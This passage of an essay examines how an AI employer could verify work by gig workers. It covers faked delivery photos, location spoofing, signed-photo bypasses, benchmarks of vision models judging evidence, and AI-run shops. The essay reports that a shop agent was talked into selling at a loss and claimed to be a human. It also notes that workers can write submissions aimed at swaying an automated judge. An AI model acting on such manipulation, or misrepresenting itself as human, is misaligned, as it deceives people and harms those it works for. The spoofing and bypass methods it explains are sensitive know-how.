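In late 2025 or the first days of 2026, Byrne Hobart ordered food through DoorDash in Austin, Texas. A driver accepted the order, immediately marked it as delivered, and sent an AI-generated image of food at Hobart's front door (Small, 2026, *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery*). Hobart posted the image next to a photo of his real door, which looked nothing like the one in the image. DoorDash banned the driver and refunded Hobart.

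Hobart admitted that his story would be easy to fake, according to ARY News' *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (2026). But another Austin customer described the same trick by a driver with the same display name, and DoorDash confirmed investigating and banning the driver. This is good evidence that such fraud happens, but it involves only one driver account, so we can't tell from it how common the fraud is.

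Hobart caught the fake because he was at home and knew his own door. An AI employer would need a reference photo of the door, or a message from the recipient. It could also have caught this driver with a clock, since nobody can collect a meal and deliver it in no time at all. (Whether software can recognise a generated image from the picture alone is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

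The cheat's identity is uncertain in this case too, because Hobart suspected that someone had hacked a real driver's account. The company may therefore have banned the wrong person. ABC News' *DoorDash steps up driver ID checks after traffic safety complaints* describes the company's checks, which include an identity document, a matching selfie, and a further check when the software detects suspicious activity.

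Image generators make it easier to fake deliveries, but people have also done it without them. Fortune's *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025) reports that a former driver pleaded guilty that year to conspiring to steal more than $2.5 million from DoorDash by getting it to pay for deliveries that never happened. An employer may therefore also need to check a platform's own "delivered" status.

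Location records can be faked too, because an app gets the phone's position from the operating system, and the user can change what the system reports. Android's developer settings, for example, let the user choose an app that supplies a false position, a feature intended for testing software. A worker at home could use it to make her phone report that it was at the post office. She could also give the phone to a friend who was going there, and the coordinates would be correct even though she stayed home.

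The location stored in an ordinary photo file is even weaker proof, because free software can change it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) classifies such data as *non-secure provenance*, meaning information about a file's origin that is easy to edit.

This describes what is technically possible, not how often workers do it. Down To Earth lists several kinds of NMMS misuse, all involving photos and attendance records rather than false coordinates, though the geotags evidently didn't prevent them. An AI employer can make faking a position more work by asking for a track of the whole trip and comparing it with the timing of the worker's messages. But a track also reveals where else the worker went, and a cheat can generate one with software.

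### Asking for something the worker could not have prepared

Old photos and pictures of other parcels work because the cheat knows in advance what the employer wants to see. The AI employer can take that advantage away with a code. For the parcel job, it would go like this:

1. The worker sends a message when she reaches the recipient's door.
2. The AI employer picks a random number, say 7391, and gives her two minutes to use it.
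3. She writes the number on a piece of paper, lays it on the parcel and takes a photo with the door in the background.
4. The employer checks the number, the time and the door.

If the image shows the right code, someone made it after the employer sent the code, which rules out an old photo. An agent can send the code at once, whereas a human client might keep the worker waiting at the door.

The code doesn't rule out editing, because a cheat may be able to insert a slip of paper into an old picture within two minutes. A gesture, such as turning the parcel upside down and covering one corner with the left hand, is probably harder to add convincingly. A shorter deadline also helps, but honest workers will miss it more often, especially in a stairwell with no signal.

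The code also doesn't prove that the photo shows the right parcel. The worker needed the tracking number to collect the parcel, so she could print a label with the same number and stick it on a shoebox at home. The employer should therefore ask for a detail it hasn't given her. For example, if the sender has told it the weight printed on the customs form, it can ask her to read that weight out.

Live video extends the same idea by letting the AI employer watch the worker film and make requests she can't predict, such as showing the street sign, then the bell, then the underside of the parcel. A cheat has to respond to each request immediately. A video that the worker records alone and uploads later is much weaker evidence because it doesn't include these requests.

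Even a live feed may not come from a camera. Okunytė (2026), in *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems*, reports that Cybernews researchers found software that makes fake photos and videos look like a live camera feed during online identity checks. The tool targets selfies, but an employer that receives video of a task from a contractor's phone has the same weakness.

In-app capture requires the worker to take the photo inside the employer's or platform's app, which doesn't accept pictures from the gallery. This stops the simplest fraud, which is submitting an existing picture. NMMS worked this way, but cheats could still point the camera at another photograph or use a clone of the app. To stop clones, the server has to check that each upload comes from the genuine app on a phone that nobody has tampered with.

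### Signed photos

A provenance record is signed data attached to an image that lists the device or program that made the image and any later edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for these records, which it calls Content Credentials.

If the worker's phone supports the standard, it computes a *hash* when she takes the photo, a short string that would change if anyone altered the image data. The phone puts the hash in a record called a manifest, along with statements about things such as the time and the device, and signs the manifest with a secret key.

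The AI employer's software recomputes the hash from the image it received and compares it with the original hash. It also checks the signature against a certificate that identifies the device or program that signed. C2PA's trust model requires this certificate to come from an authority on an approved list.

If everything matches, the employer knows that the holder of that key signed this image and that nobody has altered the protected data since. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds only two security claims in the standard's specification: software can detect tampering with the credentials, and it can detect changes to certain parts of the file. According to the paper, the standard's designers did not intend it to determine whether content is authentic, although some of its supporters have talked as if they did.

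A missing or broken signature doesn't prove fraud either. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that recompressing a photo changes its hash even if the picture looks the same. Many messaging apps recompress photos automatically. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a screenshot can lose the record entirely. An AI employer that rejected every unsigned photo would reject a lot of honest work and exclude most people who own older phones.

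The signature is also only as trustworthy as the system that produces it. *Signing Right Away* (2025) warns that a program on an untrusted device can confirm only the origin of the data it receives. If someone feeds it a fake video stream, it will sign it. Building the signing into the camera should help, but this can fail too, as Nikon found in 2025.

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photos under the C2PA standard. Within about a week a photographer, Adam Horshack, had found a way round it using the camera's multiple exposure mode, which blends several shots into one. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that he copied a picture from an unsupported camera onto the memory card and had the Z6 III blend it with a black frame. The camera signed the result as its own photo, without Horshack having to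 break any encryption.

He later did the same with an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, and the camera signed that as well. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon then suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. But the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they went on accepting the image. When Horshack forced them to check for revocation, they rejected it.

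An AI employer should therefore make sure its software checks for revocation, which takes one setting. The revocation also affected honest photographers, since Nikon told its early users that they could no longer use the credentials on their existing images as proof. If a worker had sent such a photo the week before, the employer would have had to reject it or rely on other evidence.

Even if the key is safe and the software has no flaws, the worker can display a generated picture of the parcel on a good monitor and photograph it with her own phone, which signs the photo correctly. Photos of screens used to be recognizable by their moiré, the wavy patterns that appear when a camera's pixel grid overlaps with the display's. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026), a paper about people who photograph screens to get round forwarding restrictions, notes that high-resolution displays leave fewer such traces.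 A depth sensor might reveal that the camera was facing a flat surface, if the phone has one and records the reading.

A depth sensor cannot detect a staged scene. The worker puts the real parcel outside the right door, takes a signed photo with today's code on it, then picks the parcel up again and leaves. The time, place, device and code are all correct, and the photo contains nothing for an image checker to find. The AI employer will learn that the parcel is missing only if it asks the recipient.

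## Whether an AI can judge the evidence

When a worker submits a photo, the AI employer passes it to a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, and asks whether to pay. The model has to judge separately whether the photo shows the required result, whether the photo is genuine, and whether the worker's account fits everything else the employer knows. A model can be good at one of these judgments and bad at another. For example, it might correctly recognize that a picture shows the parcel at the right door but fail to detect that the picture was generated.

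Nobody seems to have measured how well models make these judgments about work that people did for an AI employer. The closest evidence comes from rendered building sites, robots, and the kind of photos people submit in legal disputes.

### Does the photo show the requested result?

*RealityBench* is the test most like the parcel job. In it, Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models 1,378 images of rooftop solar installation and vehicle repair. They rendered the images in 3D software so that they would know exactly what each scene contained. They told each model that the photos would serve as proof of correct work, described the photo the reviewer needed, and asked whether the one shown was adequate. One task required a tape measure standing upright between the roof and the solar panel, with the number legible where the panel's frame crossed the tape.

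OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, accepting 12% of the inadequate photos and rejecting 32% of the adequate ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was close behind, at 14% and 33%. Qwen 3.8 Max rejected fewer of the adequate photos (22%) but accepted more of the inadequate ones (23%).

Results varied a lot around these averages. Astra accepted none of the inadequate photos of a circuit-breaker label, but 41% of the inadequate photos of an angle gauge on a panel. The models generally read text well but were much worse at judging small parts and how objects were positioned relative to each other. They described upright tape measures as leaning 75% of the time. The best model could tell whether a bolt was present in only 82% of cases.

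For the parcel job, a model should be able to read a four-digit code on a slip of paper. A long tracking number may be harder, since the models read a car's 17-character identification number correctly only 59% of the time on average, though Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 89% of the time. I would be cautious about relying on any of them to check whether the plumber had fitted every washer.

In the three kinds of scene where Perrault and colleagues could trace the cause of wrong rejections, the models had misread the picture in between 63% and 97% of them. The models applied the stated requirement consistently to their reading of the picture, so better instructions wouldn't fix most of the wrong rejections.

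The program used to classify photos as adequate or inadequate is an uncertain standard of comparison. Perrault and colleagues tuned it to match the majority of six human raters, four of them authors. Its results matched the majority's on 82% of 95 images held back for checking. The majority rejected four of the 24 images it accepted, so some of Astra's "wrong" rejections may be defensible. People who had no part in designing the program did about as well individually as the best models, so this is a hard judgment for anyone working from a single picture.

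The inadequate images were blurred, badly framed or taken from the wrong place, and none was made to deceive. The adequacy test also used only rendered images, although the models that did best on three related questions with rendered images also tended to do best with real photos.

Robotics offers more data, because many laboratories use vision-language models to decide whether a robot completed its task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources and tested 13 models on them. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%. This measure averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 50%. Models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved. On assembly tasks, where success depended on parts making contact, none exceeded 60%. An AI employer would face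 the same difficulty in judging whether a plug is fully in its socket.

The models in FailBench tended to judge ambiguous evidence as "success", and longer reasoning didn't help. *OSCAR* (2026), a robotics paper, compared GPT-5's judgments with human labels on 100 clips and found the opposite bias. GPT-5 recognised 45 of 50 failures but only 33 of 50 successes. Some models make both mistakes on the same task. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to an attempt that left a drawer shut, and two out of five to one that opened it.

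An employer can shift the balance between the two errors by changing how confident the model must be to accept work. *VLAW* (2026) found a small Qwen model too optimistic when it answered yes or no, and so counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false successes. But a stricter threshold normally rejects more good work too, so it improves deterrence only if the detection rate (d) rises by more percentage points than the false rejection rate (r).

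Special training helps a judge in familiar settings. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a judge that reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new attempts by a type of robot it had seen in training. On unfamiliar robots and laboratories, it was slightly worse at ranking successes above failures than the general model it was trained from. Navasardyan and colleagues found that all five specialised judges they could compare with the models they were trained from did worse than those models. So an employer that buys thousands of photos of the same kind of shelf could train a good checker for them, but for a one-off errand it has to rely on a general model. FailBench did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

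### Is the photo genuine?

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether four vision-language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B) and 136 members of the public could tell real photos from AI-generated ones. The 200 real photos were of the kind people submit in civil disputes, including delivery scenes, receipts and damaged goods. GPT-4o described each photo, and six image generators each made a fake from the description, giving 1,200 fakes.

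None of the models called a real photo fake, but they caught an average of only 5.9% of images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, the hardest generator to detect. People were right 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than chance, about 50%, on images from the two strongest generators.

A checker that almost never calls anything fake will rarely reject honest work, but it also does little to deter cheating. The perfect record on real photos doesn't rule out a small error rate, because a model that wrongly flagged 1.5% of real photos would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them.

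The four models also tended to make the same mistakes, while people's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models'. Paying for a second model therefore helps less than one might expect. A human reviewer should help more, at least on images from generators whose output people can still recognize as fake.

Specialised detectors look for traces that generators leave in an image, and they can fail abruptly when a new generator leaves different ones. *Fleet* (2026) reports that a detector called SAFE caught 100% of images from ProGAN, a generator from 2017, but only 0.1% of those from Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image). For another detector, AIDE, the rate fell from 99.5% to 4.5%. Both still recognised more than 98% of real images, so an employer that tested them only on real photos and old fakes would not notice the problem. A third, FreqNet, caught 57.6% of the Nano Banana Pro images but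 also flagged a quarter of the real ones as fake.

*A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on images from two newer generators, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. The fakes include receipts, web pages and real images in which the generator changed one detail. Four detectors that had scored between 91% and 98% on older test sets scored 57% to 83% on GPT Image2 and 72% to 81% on Nano Banana2. Guessing would score 50%. On natural scenes, the worst detector flagged 80.6% of the real images as fake and missed 61.1% of those from GPT Image2.

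Part of this drop may come from how the images were processed rather than from the generators. Zhang and colleagues shrank every image to 320 by 320 pixels, recompressed it and blurred it slightly, to imitate online sharing. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a test on scientific figures, compression alone reduced the accuracy of the detector that did best on clean images to around 70%. An AI employer should therefore ask the worker to upload the original file instead of sending it through a messaging app.

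Detectors can be trained to recognize images from new generators. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on half of their images and tested it on the rest. On documents and web pages from GPT Image2, it caught 81% of the fakes, and its accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the real ones. Those error rates would be useful, but the training and test images came from the same generators, and a dishonest contractor can switch to a newer generator that the detector wasn't trained on.

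General models may also be improving. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of generated faces, GPT-5.2 classified 45 of 48 images correctly, compared with 31 for GPT-5. But across all six models in the study, detection averaged 80.6% for faces from the generator Flux.2 Pro and only 50.4% for faces from Gemini 3. Detecting generated faces is also a different task from detecting generated photos of doorsteps. Nobody seems to have repeated Tan and colleagues' test with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. For now, an employer has more reason to rely on signed capture, despite its flaws, than on a model's assessment of whether a photo is real.

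### Does the worker's account fit everything else?

Suppose the worker writes that she reached the recipient's door at 2:15, but the post office's tracking page shows that someone collected the parcel at 2:25. Her account is wrong even if the photo looks flawless. There doesn't seem to be a benchmark for checking hired workers' accounts against other records, but the task suits software because it mostly involves comparing times, places and numbers. An agent can also compare each new photo with every photo it has received before, which would have caught some of the repeated attendance photos in India.

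*Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) describes how merchants and platform workers handle AI-made pictures of damaged goods from customers seeking refunds. The merchants and workers ask for photos from more angles, because generators often struggle to keep an object's shape consistent between views. They also inspect metadata, search for earlier copies of the image and put physical markers on goods. Some use software that flags suspect images, but it makes too many mistakes, so they check its warnings by hand before contacting a customer. Several people review the difficult or expensive cases.

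*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) argues for using independent sources to verify the claim an image supports, rather than relying on the image alone. For the parcel, that means asking the recipient.

The worker's message can also interfere with how the model reads her photo. If she writes "parcel left at the blue door, label facing up", a model may report a blue door and a label without properly checking the photo. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) calls this contextual sycophancy. One of its prompts has the model list the relevant evidence in the image, list separately what the text claims, and state whether the two conflict. An AI employer could go further and have a model describe the photo before it sees any message from the worker. Workers can also write submissions to sway an automated judge, so the employer should treat submissions only as evidence and not follow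 any instructions in them.

### What the error rates mean for a $40 job

Balanced accuracy is the average of d and 1 − r, so it converts directly into the quantity that the incentive condition needs:

d − r = 2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1.

With the guessed costs used earlier, a one-off worker stays honest only if d − r is at least 0.575. The table compares the results above with that threshold, counting inadequate photos and failed robot attempts as false proof. This probably overstates how well the checkers would detect fraud, because a cheat tries to make failed work look successful and a robot does not.

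| Source | What the checker judged | Checker | d | r | d − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrault and colleagues | Adequacy of work photos | GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 32% | 0.56 |
| *OSCAR* | Robot success | GPT-5 | 90% | 34% | 0.56 |
| Navasardyan and colleagues | Robot success | Gemini 3 Flash | – | – | 0.54 |
| Chen | Success of a familiar robot | RoboJev-27B | – | – | 0.90 |
| Tan and colleagues | Generated photos, hardest generator | Average of four models | 6% | 0% | 0.06 |
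| *Fleet* | Nano Banana Pro images | FreqNet | 58% | 25% | 0.33 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT Image2 documents and web pages | Their own detector | 81% | 5% | 0.76 |

The three general models that judged results all fall just short of the 0.575 threshold for deterrence. The small shortfall means little, since the threshold depends on what an errand costs. For a worker with $60 of future work to lose, the threshold is only 0.23, so all three models would deter her.

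But she wouldn't take the job, because with a false rejection rate of 32%, she can expect to lose $17 on an honest delivery, counting the risk to her record. The one-off worker would still expect to gain, but only $2.20.

The employer can reduce this problem by asking for another photo instead of rejecting the first. If it allows one retake and the model's errors on the two photos are independent, then at Astra's error rates an honest worker fails 10% of the time instead of 32%, and a cheat fails 77% of the time instead of 88%. The difference rises to 0.67, which is enough to deter the one-off worker. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a model that misjudges an upright tape as leaning may do so again, so the employer should ask for the second photo from a different angle.

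### Why most rejections can be wrong

A checker with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the workers it rejects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions are false, and a checker catches 90% of false submissions (d = 0.9) but also rejects 5% of honest ones (r = 0.05). On average, it rejects 45 false submissions and 47.5 honest ones, so more than half of its rejections are wrong.

This happens because honest submissions greatly outnumber false ones. If 30% of submissions were false, the same checker would reject 270 fakes and 35 honest jobs, and 89% of its rejections would be right. With 5% false and Astra's error rates from the photo test, it would reject 44 fakes and 304 honest jobs, so seven out of eight rejections would be wrong. An employer can't tell from a rejection alone how likely it is that the worker cheated, because that also depends on how common false proof is, which nobody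 knows for work for AI employers.

Good deterrence makes the problem worse. If the checks are so effective that nobody bothers to cheat, every rejection is a mistake.

It makes more sense to treat the model's rejection as a reason to look again. Suppose a second worker's visit costs $20 and always reveals the truth, as in the earlier example of random inspections. The checker in the first example flags 92.5 jobs out of 1,000, so visiting all of them costs $1,850, or $1.85 per submission. The employer still catches 90% of the fakes and no longer rejects any honest work. With Astra's figures, the visits cost about $7 per submission. Both are cheaper than random inspections, which cost $11.50 for one-off workers.

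The arrangement works only if the model flags most fakes. A checker that catches 5.9% of generated photos would send the second worker to about three of the 50 false jobs, and the employer would pay for the other 47. The employer would therefore need random visits as well. The second check also has to be independent of the original checker, because an appeal to the same model with the same photo is likely to repeat the mistake.

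### How AI shopkeepers have dealt with deception

An employer also has to deal with people who argue, make excuses and ask for exceptions over several weeks. The best evidence on this comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses.

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic ran Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Anthropic said it wanted to know whether models could work for days or weeks without human intervention. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the shop lost money and that staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. At one point Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. A second phase, with a newer model and better tools, largely ended the loss-making weeks, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly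 naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

One agent ran a similar machine in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, and another acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the machine started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after orders for a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The supervising agent evidently didn't prevent this.

These cases are better evidence about customers than about hired workers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven office machines, explains that the agents could ask Andon Labs to restock the machines for a fee. The experimenters therefore did the physical work themselves and had no reason to fake it.

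Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending business for a year, more directly tests how it handles dishonest suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists adversarial suppliers among the simulation's difficulties. According to dvmblog's *Evaluating Long Horizon Agent Performance* (2026), GPT-5.1 did poorly partly because it trusted scam suppliers and paid for stock before receiving it. Paying a one-off worker in advance would be the same mistake.

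Newer models have generally earned more, but they haven't become steadily harder to fool. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. According to a post on X that Backlist reproduces, Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, partly because it resisted adversarial agents poorly.

*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) described a simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, but a contest between models doesn't show how well any of them would handle a dishonest courier.

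### Luna and the late employee

The closest example of an AI supervising human workers is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened on 1 April 2026 and is managed by an agent called Luna. According to The Next Web, Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna chose the stock, interviewed applicants by phone and hired the staff.

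Legally, the staff work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. The company wrote in its launch post that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). These workers therefore have much more protection than someone who takes a $40 errand, and Luna did not need to judge photos before paying them.

Luna could see still images from a security camera. It saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour and then tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook, according to Claw Times, which was relaying a report by NBC News. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said this felt dystopian.

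Luna was much less strict about lateness. Andon Labs reported that one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that even then Luna first suggested a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

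Petersson thought a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. But this is one employee in one shop, and the human prompts make it hard to say what Luna would have done alone. Forgetting can't fully explain the delay, because Luna knew about the lateness well enough to issue warnings. It may have been lenient. No one has published a trial of a newer model in the same job.

### Is constant attention an advantage?

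Software can monitor work constantly and cheaply, but it saves less money over using a person than one might expect. Based on the costs Perrault and colleagues report, GPT-6 Astra costs about two cents per photo and Claude Opus 5.5 about one cent, while they estimate that a person would cost between one and twelve cents. GLM-5.3 Flash costs less than a tenth of a cent and scored only slightly lower than Astra. Speed probably matters more than price, because an agent can ask for a clearer photo while the worker is still at the door.

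Luna's case shows that attention is of little use without a reliable record. It reacted to one glance at a phone, but responded to 17 late arrivals with nothing firmer than warnings and training. Ordinary software could fix much of this, so an AI employer shouldn't leave such things to the model's memory or judgment. A database can count late shifts, and a fixed rule can bring up the policy after the third one. A spending limit can also stop an agent from paying a supplier before delivery, however convincing the supplier is.

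Credulity is harder to fix, because someone still has to decide whether an unusual excuse is true. A rule that rejects every excuse would punish an honest courier who really did find the post office closed. Human supervisors have an advantage here that has little to do with intelligence, because different supervisors fall for different stories. An agent that handles hundreds of jobs may fall for the same one every time, so a cheat who finds an excuse that works can keep using it until somebody compares the cases.

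## How workers respond to monitoring and to a machine employer

The incentive condition assumes that people cheat less when cheating is more likely to cost them money. Economists have tested this in field experiments on teachers, nurses and village officials, all of whom answered to human institutions. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with an AI employer. Most of the evidence about machines comes from laboratory games that test whether people are less honest or less cooperative when the other party is software.

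### Photos that decide the pay

Seva Mandir, a charity in Rajasthan, India, runs village schools with one teacher each, so a school closes whenever its teacher is absent. In August 2003, teachers were absent 44% of the time, even though the charity scolded persistent absentees and threatened to dismiss them. It then gave cameras to the teachers of 57 randomly chosen schools. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) compared these schools with 56 that got no cameras.

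A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The camera recorded the date and time, and heavy tape and a seal over its buttons kept the teacher from resetting the clock. A day counted as valid if the two photos were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month, plus 50 rupees for each valid day after the tenth. Teachers in the comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

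Researchers visited every school unannounced about once a month. Over 30 months, teachers were absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the others. Four years after the start, the gap was smaller, with absence at 28% in the camera schools and 39% in the others.

The visits also show how accurate the photos were. The researchers had both a visit and a photo record for the same day in 1,337 cases, and the two agreed in 80% of them. In 13% of cases the school was open but the photos didn't count, often because they were less than five hours apart. In the other 7% the photos were valid but the visitor found the school closed, usually because the teacher had left in the middle of the day.

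If schools were closed at about 21% of these visits, these figures imply that the photo rule rejected roughly 69% of the closures and 16% of the open days. The detection rate minus the false rejection rate (d − r) was therefore about 0.5, though the true figure may be higher because some of the rejected days really were short. General AI models did about as well at judging work photos and robots, and in these schools a difference of about 0.5 was enough to halve absence.

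One reason is that, in the incentive condition, faking a day of work took nearly as much effort as doing it. A teacher had to appear at the school twice, five hours apart, with eight children. An AI employer can aim for the same thing by asking for one photo at the post office counter and another at the recipient's door. A worker who has been to both places saves almost no effort by not handing over the parcel, though she might still want to keep it.

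The cameras and the new pay rule were introduced together, so either could have halved absence. The pay rule helps to separate the two effects because a teacher who had worked only five days by the 21st day of a 26-day month could no longer earn a bonus that month. Duflo and colleagues found that attendance among such teachers jumped at the start of the next month, when they could earn the bonus again. Attendance did not jump among teachers who were already earning the bonus. The cameras recorded both groups throughout, so the money must have mattered. In a model that the researchers fitted to the daily records, pay accounts for the whole difference in attendance between the two sets of schools.

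The teachers were as likely to be teaching when a visitor arrived as teachers in the comparison schools, and their pupils' test scores rose. They didn't compensate by neglecting their classes, even though the multitask problem might lead one to expect it.

For an AI employer, the most useful finding is that people respond when their pay depends on photos, even imperfect ones. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to one-off tasks. These teachers had a continuing local job, knew the charity and could telephone it when a camera broke. A stranger hired for a $40 errand has none of these advantages and may not believe that the photo will affect her pay.

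### Why the nurses stopped coming

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) evaluated a similar scheme that Seva Mandir began for government nurses in 2006. Three times a day, the nurses used a machine to stamp the date and time on a register on the wall of their health centre, rather than taking photos. Seva Mandir counted the absences and sent the figures to the health administration, which paid the nurses. Under the new rules, a nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence. If she missed that many again in a second month, the administration would suspend her.

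At centres with a single nurse, the charity monitored only Mondays. In the first six months, unannounced visitors found the nurse present on 59% of Mondays, compared with about 30% at centres outside the scheme. Over the next eight months the figure was 43% for both groups.

The official records didn't show this collapse, because recorded absences stayed flat while attendance fell. Missed days were increasingly recorded as "exempt days", when the nurse was supposedly at a meeting or doing a survey in the villages. Local health officials were supposed to verify these days, but they either granted false exemptions or let the nurses invent them. Days lost to "machine problems" also increased, and some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp until she got a new one, and the monitor could give her one only if she was there to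 receive it, so she could avoid monitoring by staying away.

The stamping machine was probably harder to fool than the teachers' cameras. But Seva Mandir paid the teachers itself and applied its own rule. With the nurses, it could only give figures to officials, who had to deal with the nurses' complaints. *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the evaluation, concludes that such incentives quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over how to apply them.

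Another Indian reform, which monitored attendance at public health centres, ran into the same trouble. The officials above the doctors expected them to be present only half the time. The government had started the reform itself, but according to *Deal with the Devil* (2014), officials at every level were reluctant to use the better data to enforce the rules, for fear of upsetting the staff. Their fear had some basis, since staff at the monitored centres were less satisfied, and nurses, technicians and pharmacists were harder to hire there.

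Software that follows a fixed payment rule has an advantage over the health officials because it doesn't have to face angry colleagues. But it still needs a rule for missing evidence. If the AI employer pays whenever a worker says that her phone died, reports of dead phones will become common, as broken machines did among the nurses. If it never pays without a photo, an honest worker with a dead phone loses $40, as some labourers lost wages when India's attendance app failed. It would do better to hold the payment and ask for evidence that doesn't depend on her phone, such as a message from the recipient.

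### When an audit is certain but its findings are weak

Unlike an attendance record, an audit is a close inspection of finished work by the employer. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, a randomly chosen group of villages learned that their projects would certainly be audited.

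To measure theft independently, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. On average, about 24% of the money was missing.

The share of money missing was about eight percentage points lower in villages that expected an audit. *Monitoring Corruption* reports that this reduction more than justified the cost of the audits. But almost 20% of the money was still missing when an audit was certain.

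Olken's explanation is that the auditors mostly found procedural faults, which could not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and the main penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. In the incentive condition, d is the probability of an audit multiplied by the probability that the audit exposes the cheating, so d stays low even when an audit is certain if audits rarely expose cheating. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, so some of the corruption may have shifted to forms that the auditors were less likely to object to.

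Visiting a doorstep should be more conclusive than auditing a village's accounts, because the inspector can establish whether the parcel is there or with the recipient. Inspecting the plumber's finished wall would be less conclusive, more like the Indonesian audits.

### How rare can the checks be?

An employer using the $20 visits from the earlier example, which expose every fake, can inspect a smaller share of jobs when the worker has more to lose. If she saves $23 by cheating and would lose S in total by being caught, the employer needs to inspect at least 23/S of her jobs.

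| What the worker stands to lose | Share of jobs to inspect | Average cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 57.5% | $11.50 |
| $100 | 23% | $4.60 |
| $200 | 11.5% | $2.30 |
| $400 | 5.75% | $1.15 |

Few couriers would put down a $360 deposit to get a $40 errand. But an employer with many errands can instead raise the stake by hiring one courier for ten of them and holding all $400 until she has finished. It then picks one of the ten at random and sends someone to check it. She gets the $400 if that job is genuine and nothing if it's fake.

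If a worker fakes one of ten jobs, she saves $23 but has a one in ten chance of losing $400, an average loss of $40, so faking isn't worth it. Each further fake adds the same saving and the same average loss, and if she fakes all ten she is certain to be caught. The employer pays for one visit per ten jobs, or $2 a job.

The weakness of this scheme is that an honest worker can go unpaid if the visitor makes a mistake. An honest worker expects to gain $150 from the batch. If the visitor wrongly condemns 5% of genuine jobs, the expected gain falls to $130, but 5% of honest workers get nothing for $250 worth of effort. The employer should therefore pay for another visit before withholding such a large sum. The employer also needs workers who trust it to pay in the end, and a program with no track record may find few.

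The worker must believe that inspections happen but be unable to predict which job the employer will inspect. The employer can achieve both by leaving the choice to an outside draw. For example, it could number the ten jobs and announce in advance that it will visit the one matching the last digit of that evening's lottery result. Neither side can rig the draw, and the worker can check the result. Similarly, in Olken's study, auditors visited one village in each participating subdistrict early on, mainly to show that the threat of audits was real.

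When the job is to gather information, the employer may be able to check the work without a visit. If it wants the opening hours of 50 shops and already knows the hours of ten, it can include those ten in the list without telling the worker which they are. A worker who makes up her answers will get most of the ten wrong.

### Who checks the second worker?

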